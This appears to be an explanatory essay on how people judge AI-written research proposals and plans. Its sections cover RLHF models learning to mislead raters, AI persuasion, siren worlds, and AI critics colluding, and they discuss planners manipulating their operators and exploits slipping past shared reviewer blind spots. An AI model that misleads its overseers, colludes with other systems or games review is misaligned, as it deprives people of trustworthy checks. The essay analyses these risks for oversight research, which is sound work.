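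*HindSight* (2026) offers indirect evidence by checking AI-generated ideas against research that appeared later. For one of its two idea-generating systems, the ideas that an LLM judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers (a correlation of −0.29), while those it rated as more feasible were more likely to match. However, an original idea may match no later paper because nobody else has thought of it. The result is also weak evidence about human experts, because the judge was an LLM.

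### Search strength, which the study did not vary

The execution study shows how far experts overrated a set of selected AI ideas, but not whether selection caused the overestimate. The researchers did not carry out a random sample of Claude's 1,400 distinct ideas, so the selected ones have no comparison group. Experts might have overrated Claude's unselected proposals just as much, and the ranker might even have improved the set. Measuring the effect of selection would require carrying out both top-ranked ideas and ideas drawn at random.

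The stakes were also much lower than for a flood barrier, since a prompting method that does no better than existing ones wastes only about 100 hours of work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result is out of date as a measure of what AI systems can do. Experts' difficulty in judging proposals without results is less likely to be out of date, because it affected the human ideas too.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of search but selected ideas by their measured results instead of by opinion. Language models proposed changes to a training program, other model calls wrote the code, and the system ran the experiments. One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4%. An evolutionary search, in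 which the model saw earlier results and built on the successful ideas, reached 69.4%. The best student in a graduate class with the same assignment had reached 68.8%.

More search did not always produce better ideas. Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving over ten rounds, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 soon levelled off. Training a model by reinforcement learning on the measured results raised the average quality of its ideas but did not improve its best one, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

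Measured results can mislead too. The 69.4% is the highest of hundreds of scores on the same validation problems, so some of it may be luck. During early development of a second task, which involved predicting text, some of the models' changes gave the program access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers rewrote the test to prevent this.

### Newer proposals and agents that do the research themselves

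Most recent systems still search for proposals that will win approval before anyone carries them out. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to find gaps in existing methods, borrow solutions from other fields and write proposals. Most of the reward comes in equal parts from an LLM judge's assessment, agreement with a published paper on the same problem and overlap with that paper's citations. The trained system scored 14.0% higher than the strongest open-source rival, but nobody carried out its proposals.

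The judge in that comparison was Qwen3.6-27B, the same base model that the researchers had trained to write the proposals. They acknowledge that LLM judges can favour their own output, and checked their measures with other evaluations and human annotation. They also object that carrying out proposals is expensive and that the results reflect the implementer's skill as well as the quality of the idea. The execution study dealt with the second problem by randomly assigning ideas to the researchers who carried them out.

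*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) paired 26 ideas that their authors had carried out with untested rewrites. A judge with only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten of the pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, since there are no results for them. But an author who has run the experiments may have dropped an attractive feature because it failed, which a judge can't tell from the text alone.

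*IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts rate proposals from newer models alongside papers from 2026, without telling them which were which. The experts flagged 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so their ratings were only partly blind. The quality gap was mainly in execution, although the experts were again judging proposals that nobody had carried out.

AI agents can now also carry out their own ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the kind of data given to a model changes. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed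 the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but they rejected both finished papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents succeeded at the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical faults themselves. But they dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried several ways of detecting changed data, failed, and then argued that its whole approach could not work.

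This failure differs from the one in the execution study, where skilled people carried out the AI ideas and many of the ideas proved weak. Here the opening ideas resembled those of researchers who went on to produce a conference submission, so the agents' poor papers are not good evidence that the ideas were bad. A city that lets AI systems build its flood defences would need to assess how well those systems can build, as well as whether the plan is sound.

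Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found more realistic data. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The researchers disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan further tests with newer models.

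Before the experiments, 12 of the paper's co-authors predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents did not. These experts underestimated the agents' engineering, so forecasts made before execution can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

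The agents also received AI reviews of their drafts. Their own reviewing system never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the faults human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

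## Human raters who approve more wrong answers after training

The execution study had no unselected ideas for comparison. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to compare models before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which is training against a reward model or a similar imitation of people's judgements. People approved more of the models' outputs after the training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

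### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, a model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit.

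In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the roughly 34 benchmark tests for its problem. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

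Wen and colleagues used three rewards. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on chatbot users' general preferences between answers. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

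| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

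Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs, so a few gullible raters can't explain these results. The raters didn't try less hard either. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the programming result comes from only ten raters, and a test across them barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

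### Training on correct answers instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, which they gave only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters judged 160 questions per task, and these models misled them far less often than the models trained on imitations of human judgement did.

The comparison suggests that the problem came mainly from what the imperfect rewards missed, not from optimization itself. The evidence is weaker for the questions, because the accurate reward ignored the quality of the argument. The arguments were often unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. Some wrong answers may therefore have failed to mislead raters only because training did not reward the model for arguing well. The evidence from the programs is stronger, since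 raters became both more confident and better calibrated.

### Unfamiliar outputs or a better appearance

Training could have misled the raters by finding outputs outside their experience (an extremal effect) or by making outputs look better without improving them (a causal effect).

The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two possible answers, so the model must have defended the same wrong one both times, and only the change in its arguments can explain the rise in approval. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, which helped raters reject them. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked more convincing, even when the model had invented it.

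The programs are harder to classify. Wrong programs written before training usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those written after training often passed all of the rater's tests. That is a change in appearance, like the polished appendix in the flood example. But the later programs were also more complex and harder to read, so they may have been less like the code the student raters knew. Wen and colleagues did not measure familiarity, and separating the two effects would take a different experiment.

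Neither effect requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a problem, of which 35 are correct, 20 are wrong but pass the two simple tests, and 45 are wrong and fail at least one. (These numbers are invented.) Training makes the rewarded programs more common. If it removed every program that failed, 64% of the rest would be correct, but all the remaining wrong programs would pass the simple tests, up from 31% before training. A rater who relied on such tests would then catch none of them. Unlike a planner that models its reviewers, the model needs no representation of raters for this to happen.

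Correctness also rises in this example, but it barely rose in the experiment, perhaps because passing two simple tests was easier to learn than solving the problems.

The lack of intention may also make these errors harder to detect. An earlier probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the RLHF model, it did little better than guessing.

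### What the models could not see

The strongest criticism concerns Wen and colleagues' training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 89% of these excerpts contained too little information to identify the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

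They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The missing text was probably not the only cause. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They also repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human study. Their result does not show that the corrected model wouldn't mislead raters, because a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing.

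The criticism of the programming task is weaker. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the missing passages as a way to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, and point out that common training software shortens its inputs. They argue that the deception was unintended because they never trained or prompted the model to deceive, but accept that others may define "unintended" differently.

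The original paper presented its training as standard practice, and the critique seriously weakens that claim for the question-answering task. The experiment is still useful for understanding training against a judge who can't check the truth, such as a reviewer of a 40-kilometre flood barrier. But in most of the question-answering training, the model couldn't find the right answer, so it could earn more reward almost only by arguing better. A planner that can work out which barriers are better may improve its designs as well as its arguments.

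### More time, tools and AI assistance

Raters would probably do better on the questions with more time, because people who read without a time limit supplied the correct answers. However, Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits. Errors still got past the programming raters, who could run the programs but mostly wrote the kind of simple test that the model had learned to pass.

Studies of AI assistance have had mixed results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences from Google's Gemini models with and without help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages raised this to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy, because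 raters followed the verdict even when it was wrong.

The best system let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the remaining sentences to groups of raters who saw only the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In a later round, the more practised raters scored 82.7% without help across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it. A panel that has tested an AI assistant once would therefore need to test it again as its members gain experience.

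In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall benefit from two simple kinds of assistance. Their participants knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the system was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the system's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

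In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after) with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about COVID-19, also found that people judged more accurately after a debate than with a single adviser, which often left them wrong but more confident.

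Even so, 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Combining several people's votes may add more. The best group method in Carro and colleagues' experiments, a weighted vote, reached 65.3%. Debate doesn't help in every form. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing fact-checks side by side, the raters' accuracy did not improve.

These experiments show that some kinds of help can improve raters' accuracy. But none of them compared assisted raters' accuracy on a model's outputs before and after RLHF, as Wen and colleagues did for unassisted raters, so they don't show whether the same help would make up for the accuracy raters lose when the model is trained this way.

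### Persuading people and passing expert review

AI systems can also be very persuasive when told to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, since revised) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one study, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation. Elite competitive debaters moved these ratings by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

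Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experimental groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how often that partner's claims were inaccurate.

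The experts in this study competed against the AI, and the audience were volunteers from online surveys. The volunteers had no duty to check what they read, no specialist colleagues to consult and nothing to lose by changing their minds. Their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a review panel can take weeks, demand the underlying data and ask an independent engineer to repeat the calculations. Most of the effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

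The study also measured movement towards a position, not accuracy. It counted people as persuaded whether they had moved towards a sound policy for good reasons or been misled by false claims. Showing that AI can defeat expert plan review would require an experiment in which qualified reviewers, using their normal procedures on plans with known results, approved more bad plans.

The finding about the number of claims is still relevant to the flood panel, because a planning system can add technical claims as easily as it writes appendices. A page limit might remove some of this advantage, but the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters even when its messages were short and slow.

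## Can people safely choose among a superhuman planner's proposals?

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study judged answers that other people could check with more time. If a planner were much better at planning than any person, perhaps nobody could tell whether its best plan was good. Researchers disagree about how well human approval would then protect people. Neither side has experiments on such planners, so the dispute depends on their assumptions about how many bad plans there are, whether a search would reach them and how well they would score.

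### Futures that pass inspection

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) considers whole futures instead of single projects. He starts with a superintelligent AI that is evil and has hidden this from its builders. They have confined it so tightly that it can only design future worlds, show them to people and supply the steps that would bring each one about. It does all this honestly, and the steps work perfectly for any world people approve, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show.

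People judge these worlds by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria, which include their values, the measures they use to summarise what they see and any clever checks they devise to find out what is really happening. These criteria are far simpler than a whole future, so the AI can design a world that meets them all and put as much suffering as possible where nobody will look. Armstrong calls this a siren world. He imagines one that looks strange and frightening at first but seems to teach inspectors more about goodness the longer they study it.

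Armstrong then removes the AI from the argument. Any such world that an evil designer could construct is already one of the possible worlds, so a search through all of them would come across it. The substation schemes reached the flood panel in a similar way, without anyone trying to deceive the panel.

Armstrong thinks good worlds and siren worlds would both lose to "marketing worlds", in which everything serves to meet the inspection criteria. He considers the argument that good worlds might outnumber siren worlds among the top scorers, because being happy is easier than pretending to be. A siren world needs both the misery and some means of hiding it. But people in a good world don't spend their days proving to a possible observer that they are happy. Armstrong compares a superintelligence that looks after happy, independent people with one that controls lifelike puppets. If both superintelligences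 know how an outsider will score their worlds, the world of puppets can get the higher score.

He thinks adding checks doesn't solve this problem. If people apply a summary score, then an automated test and then a quick inspection, the search will favour worlds that pass all three.

The argument is most convincing for an exhaustive search, which nobody can carry out. If one in 10³⁰ random worlds were a siren world, a search of a trillion would have about one chance in 10¹⁸ of including one. When a reader asked how anyone could search through possible universes, Armstrong replied that people might one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, then glance at the result and approve or reject it. He accepted that this was closer to the original case, in which an AI designs the world, than to a search.

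### Choosing an acceptable future at random

Armstrong's remedy is a form of satisficing, or settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. People would decide which worlds are acceptable and pick one of those at random. Siren and marketing worlds score highest, but they are rare, so ordinary acceptable worlds should far outnumber them.

The worked model of search strength supports this. A random pick from the plans that score at least 3 is an exploit about one time in 1,700, however many plans the generator writes. The highest-scoring of a million plans, by contrast, is almost always an exploit. The random pick has an average quality of 1.8, somewhat below the model's peak of 2.3.

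Random choice offers no such protection if an evil AI writes all the proposals, because every acceptable one could then be a siren world. Random choice also requires a pool that contains good worlds. Armstrong expects a thousand random worlds to contain neither a siren world nor anything good. He thinks finding good ones might take at least a trillion, and the danger of siren worlds grows with the size of the search.

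He also suggests searching only the futures that could follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. That gives about 33 million futures, which is probably too few to include a marketing world by chance, but they are likely to include an acceptable world because the decisions matter. The proposal depends on none of the decisions switching on an AI that itself optimises for the inspection criteria.

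### When most working plans are harmful

Armstrong's argument requires only a few bad worlds. The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further, arguing that harmful plans could be the usual result of asking for something difficult. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post that paraphrases a conversation with him, gives the example of a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work.

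Most possible plans wouldn't work. Most of those that would work involve acquiring resources or power, which help with almost any hard task. Human values are complicated, so most ways of acquiring power would violate them somehow. This is true whoever chooses among the plans, so even an honest AI system with no aims of its own could return a harmful plan if people asked only for one that works.

According to the post, people who read the plans to reject harmful ones might not recognise them, and would have to read a great many plans before reaching a good one. Suppose only one plan in a million is good, and reviewers approve every good plan and catch 99% of the bad ones. They would approve about 10,000 bad plans for every good one. At half an hour per plan, they would also spend about 500,000 hours for each good plan they found. If half the plans were good, 99% of the plans these same reviewers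 approved would be good.

The share of good plans therefore matters a great deal, but the size of plan space doesn't determine it. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet language models rarely write gibberish because they are trained on human text. Similarly, a generator trained on engineering projects would mostly propose recognisable flood defences. Wentworth's argument is stronger when a search goes far beyond familiar plans, or when people want something no familiar plan can achieve.

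In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the same argument would apply to much safer tasks. He replaces curing cancer with tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument fails for chess, because chess programs already beat grandmasters without seeking power. Ngo is willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but the argument's steps are the same in both cases, so something else must determine at what point tasks become dangerous.

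One reader suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that difficulty rather than at half or ten times it. Other readers pointed out that a chess program considers only moves, while a more general planner with the same goal might think of drugging its opponent. Ngo agreed that systems more capable of pursuing goals in the world would do better, but he doubted that a system needs this ability to do very well.

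This suggests that the city look at what a planner can propose. If the planner can change only the length, height and position of a barrier, it resembles a chess program. If it can also propose land purchases, new laws and political campaigns, it has many more ways to get a barrier built, including some that a panel of flood engineers has no experience judging.

### Plans that people couldn't have found

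In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed a system that makes better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select those plans, and he saw no obvious safety in having people relay them. In his example, a superintelligence designs a dangerous nanomachine, and it makes little difference whether the system sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person reads it and types it into an email.

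Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan. His example of a safe planner was one line of code that prints a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. To find a plan that people couldn't have found themselves, a system must understand many complicated things about the world and use that understanding to choose a course of action. If the search is aimed even slightly wrong, he argued, the plan could be very dangerous.

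But a plan that is hard to find may still be easy to check. A mathematical proof can take decades to find, and a computer may then verify it in seconds. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would immediately make that the priority, though he knew of no such proof. Ngo suggested that science is harder to delegate safely because people must understand and judge the answers, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor.

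An engineer can calculate whether a gate in a flood barrier will withstand a given surge without knowing how to design a better gate. But it is much harder to be sure that nobody has overlooked a way for 40 kilometres of gates to fail together.

The arguments differ in what they assume about bad plans.

| Argument | How many bad plans | How the search reaches them | Why people approve them |
|---|---|---|---|
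| Siren world with an evil designer | One is enough | The designer creates it | It meets every inspection criterion |
| Siren world without a designer | At least one | The search covers all possible worlds | It scores higher than the good worlds |
| Marketing world | A few | The search is very large | Everything in it serves to raise its score |
| Wentworth's list of plans | Most plans that work | The search selects for success at a hard task | Reviewers can't recognise the harm |
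| Yudkowsky's argument | No particular number | The search finds plans beyond human ability | Reviewers can't follow all the consequences |

If a generator mostly wrote harmless plans, that would be evidence against applying Wentworth's argument to it. We would still learn little about siren worlds, which could be too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size.

### Drexler's division of labour

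Drexler's open agency model separates planning, criticism and execution. He objects to picturing advanced AI as one agent that makes plans internally and then acts on them. His approach relies on people giving the same goal to several different generative models and having several independent critics evaluate the results. Other agents must be able to carry out the plans, so the plans have to exist outside the models, where people may be able to read them too. Drexler considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection.

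Drexler's *Role Architectures* leaves the choice of plan to people, with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain the options. People would carry out the chosen plan in steps, reviewing and revising it as results came in, so that no single proposal or action was too risky. Drexler thinks this would let people take on ambitious work with AI systems that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

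Staged execution makes his model very different from Armstrong's thought experiment, where people approve an entire future at once. The panel's overestimate of the 40-kilometre barrier's benefit grows with the barrier's length. The overestimate is only 2 points at 10 kilometres, 8 points at 20, which is about the size of the panel's ordinary errors, and 18 points at 30. If the city can measure the benefit of the finished part, it can stop or change the design before reaching 40 kilometres.

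Carrying out a plan in stages helps less when the harm begins only at the end. River water may not start to collect behind the barrier until the last gap closes, and a storm severe enough to test the gates may not come for decades.

Rejecting poorly explained plans has a similar limit. It removes plans that reviewers know they don't understand, but keeps those they wrongly think they understand. A planner trained to win approval may also learn to write explanations that are as convincing and misleading as the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study. Requiring every scheme to list the power supply for each pump would expose the shared substation, but someone has to know to ask for that list.

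### Could the critics collude?

AI critics might cooperate with the planner and let a bad plan through. Drexler argues that people can readily prevent this, even among superintelligent systems. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely and interact repeatedly. Designers can use many different systems, give them opposing tasks and restrict their communication. They can also start each task with a fresh copy of a model, with no memory of earlier tasks.

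Collusion is especially fragile if a single critic can expose the plan by reporting a fault. If each of 20 critics independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, all 20 stay silent only 12% of the time.

Yudkowsky has objected that systems much smarter than people would probably find a way to cooperate if they could all gain from it. Drexler considers this too vague to justify dismissing the whole approach. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so a single failed arrangement doesn't refute him. But the city would need to know that its own arrangement prevents collusion. Drexler also accepts that several copies of one model must sometimes count as a single source of information.

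### The danger inside the planner

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) presents an earlier version of Drexler's approach, describing advanced AI as a collection of services for different tasks instead of a single agent. Soares (2022), also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises this version in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects such services to be either too limited for the hardest tasks or dangerous in themselves. In his view, if one service has enough general intelligence for those tasks, people face the whole problem of making a powerful AI system do what they want within that service.

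Soares worries that a system's abilities may extend to new situations while its grasp of people's goals does not. It could behave well throughout training and still pursue the wrong goal later.

When someone quoted this objection in a discussion of a related design, Drexler replied that it came from confusing the services model with his argument about collusion, which doesn't require any component to have limited intelligence. His reply answers the claim that the system would be too weak, but the planning component could still be as dangerous as Soares fears, and Drexler would rely on the surrounding arrangement to contain it. He also points out that writing a long-term plan can be a short, self-contained task, so the planner needs no lasting memory.

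Ngo and Yudkowsky considered a similar case, a planner built only to solve hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be noticeably less dangerous. But if someone described the real world to it as its next hypothetical problem, it would produce dangerous plans without any change to its internal workings.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that davidad has since largely replaced, proposes a related design. He accepted that the system's general intelligence would be concentrated in the planning stage. He proposed to direct it with formal specifications and have software check its plans against them, so that safety would depend less on how good a plan looks to people. However, an omission in the specifications could cause the same problem as a reviewer's blind spot.

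### Planning for results or for approval

Suppose the flood planner simulates storms and chooses the scheme with the best simulated results. The panel's blind spots don't affect that choice, so a disastrous scheme gets built only if the simulation overrates it and the panel also misses the fault. If the planner instead chooses the scheme that the panel is most likely to approve, it searches directly for anything that raises approval, including faults that the panel can't see. People reading a single proposal might not be able to tell which kind of planner wrote it.

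Even a planner that aims only at good results may take approval into account, because a barrier that the panel rejects protects nobody. Suppose scheme A would bring 80 points of benefit and has a 50% chance of approval, while scheme B would bring 60 points and has a 90% chance. Submitting A has an expected benefit of 40 points, and submitting B has an expected benefit of 54. A planner that considers the effect of showing its plans to people will submit B and also has a reason to make either scheme sound more convincing.

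To avoid this, designers could have the planner score every scheme as though the panel had already approved it. Scheme A would then win by 80 points to 60. But later training the planner on the panel's verdicts could undo this separation.

Ngo expected Yudkowsky to point out that if people train a planner by giving feedback on its plans, nothing ensures that it learns to make good plans rather than plans that get good feedback. Yudkowsky replied that avoiding this problem would still leave a system that selects plans for their effects on the world, which he thought was dangerous in itself.

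Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completed such a thought.

Ngo also suggested comparing the extra reward a planner gets from understanding people with the extra reward it gets from improving at engineering. If the gain from engineering is much larger, training might produce a good engineer with little skill at manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that evolution rewarded humans for simpler skills, such as making handaxes and outwitting one another, and that the same general abilities later let them build nuclear power plants, which evolution had never rewarded them for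 doing.

Their exchange doesn't settle how a particular training method would turn out. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding correct answers instead of approval would help, but the city can't check a barrier the way those researchers checked answers.

Selection for approval can also happen outside training. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler warns that people keep and spread AI systems whose results appeal to them, and that this can favour harmful systems even if nobody intends it. He compares these systems to domesticated plants, which include tobacco as well as corn. If the city renews its contract with whichever supplier gets the most schemes approved, it selects planners for winning approval, however the suppliers trained them.

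### Reviewers who miss the same faults

Critics can also let a bad plan through without colluding, because none of them notices what is wrong with it. Making them compete or restricting their communication won't help if they all lack the same knowledge. This is a particular risk if one large model fills several roles, as Drexler's design allows.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of exploits and the city builds a scheme only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of exploits. If they miss the same exploits, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds no protection. In between, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A modest correlation of 0.3 raises this share from 1% to 3.7%.

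A strong search can find exploits that get past independent reviewers too. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is an exploit, as in the worked model, and that any exploit both reviewers miss will outscore every good plan. With a million candidates, the chance that an exploit wins is about 10% if the reviewers' misses are independent and 63% if they are identical. With 10 million candidates, these chances rise to 63% and more than 99.99%. In this example, the city can search ten times as many plans at the same risk if the misses are independent rather than identical.

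Reviewers usually share only some of their blind spots, but the shared ones account for more of the exploits that get through as reviewers are added. Suppose 20 of 1,000 exploits depend on a fault that no reviewer can see, and each reviewer independently misses 80 of the other 980. About 27 exploits then get past two reviewers, including all 20 with the invisible fault. That fault was present in 2% of the exploits before review and in about 75% of those that get through. A third reviewer with the same miss rate raises this to 97%.

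If the planner learns from the reviewers' verdicts, it may also produce the invisible fault more often. Suppose training raises the share of exploits with that fault from 2% to 50%. Each reviewer then misses 54% of exploits, and about 50% get past both, although neither reviewer has changed. A miss rate that the city measured before this training would be far too low.

The most useful reviewer to add is therefore one who can catch problems the others can't, even if that reviewer is less accurate overall. For the shared substation, an electrical engineer could help more than several more flood experts. FACTS filled that role in drug screening.

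The city could test for shared misses by planting 100 known exploits among the plans it sends for review. Two reviewers who each missed 10 would share about one miss if their errors were independent and all 10 if their errors were identical. Drexler similarly suggests using AI systems to devise harmful plans that test the defences against them. But a test can include only faults that the people or systems preparing it can think of. If they too overlook shared substations, the test won't reveal that the reviewers share this blind spot.

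## Limiting search and refusing unfamiliar plans

Even when every reviewer misses the same fault, the city can reduce the chance that the planner finds a plan with that fault. It can limit how hard the planner searches, or reject kinds of plans that its panel has never learned to judge. Either way, the city also loses some good plans.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on search in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people trust, ranks its plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it draws from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

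Let p(a) be the probability that the base distribution produces plan a. Drawing from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each plan in that fraction by 1/q and reduces the probability of every other plan to zero. The probability P(a) of choosing plan a is therefore never more than p(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm the plan would do, and h(a) is never negative, then

Σ P(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·h(a)

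Expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Nobody needs to know which plans are harmful for this to hold.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, quantilization is optimal among the strategies that limit harm in this way. The random draw is essential because a planner that always chose the same plan could happen to choose the one that does all the harm.

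In the worked model, where exploits are one plan in 100,000 and outscore nearly everything else, the results depend on q as follows.

| Top fraction (q) | Exploits among choices | Average score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.002% | 50% | 7.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.001% | almost 100% | 8.0 | −5.0 |

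At q = 0.1%, exploits are about 1% of choices and expected quality is about 2.3, roughly the best that taking the top score could achieve at any n. As q falls further, the average score keeps rising while quality falls sharply. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky because lowering q seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. They also ask how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable q.

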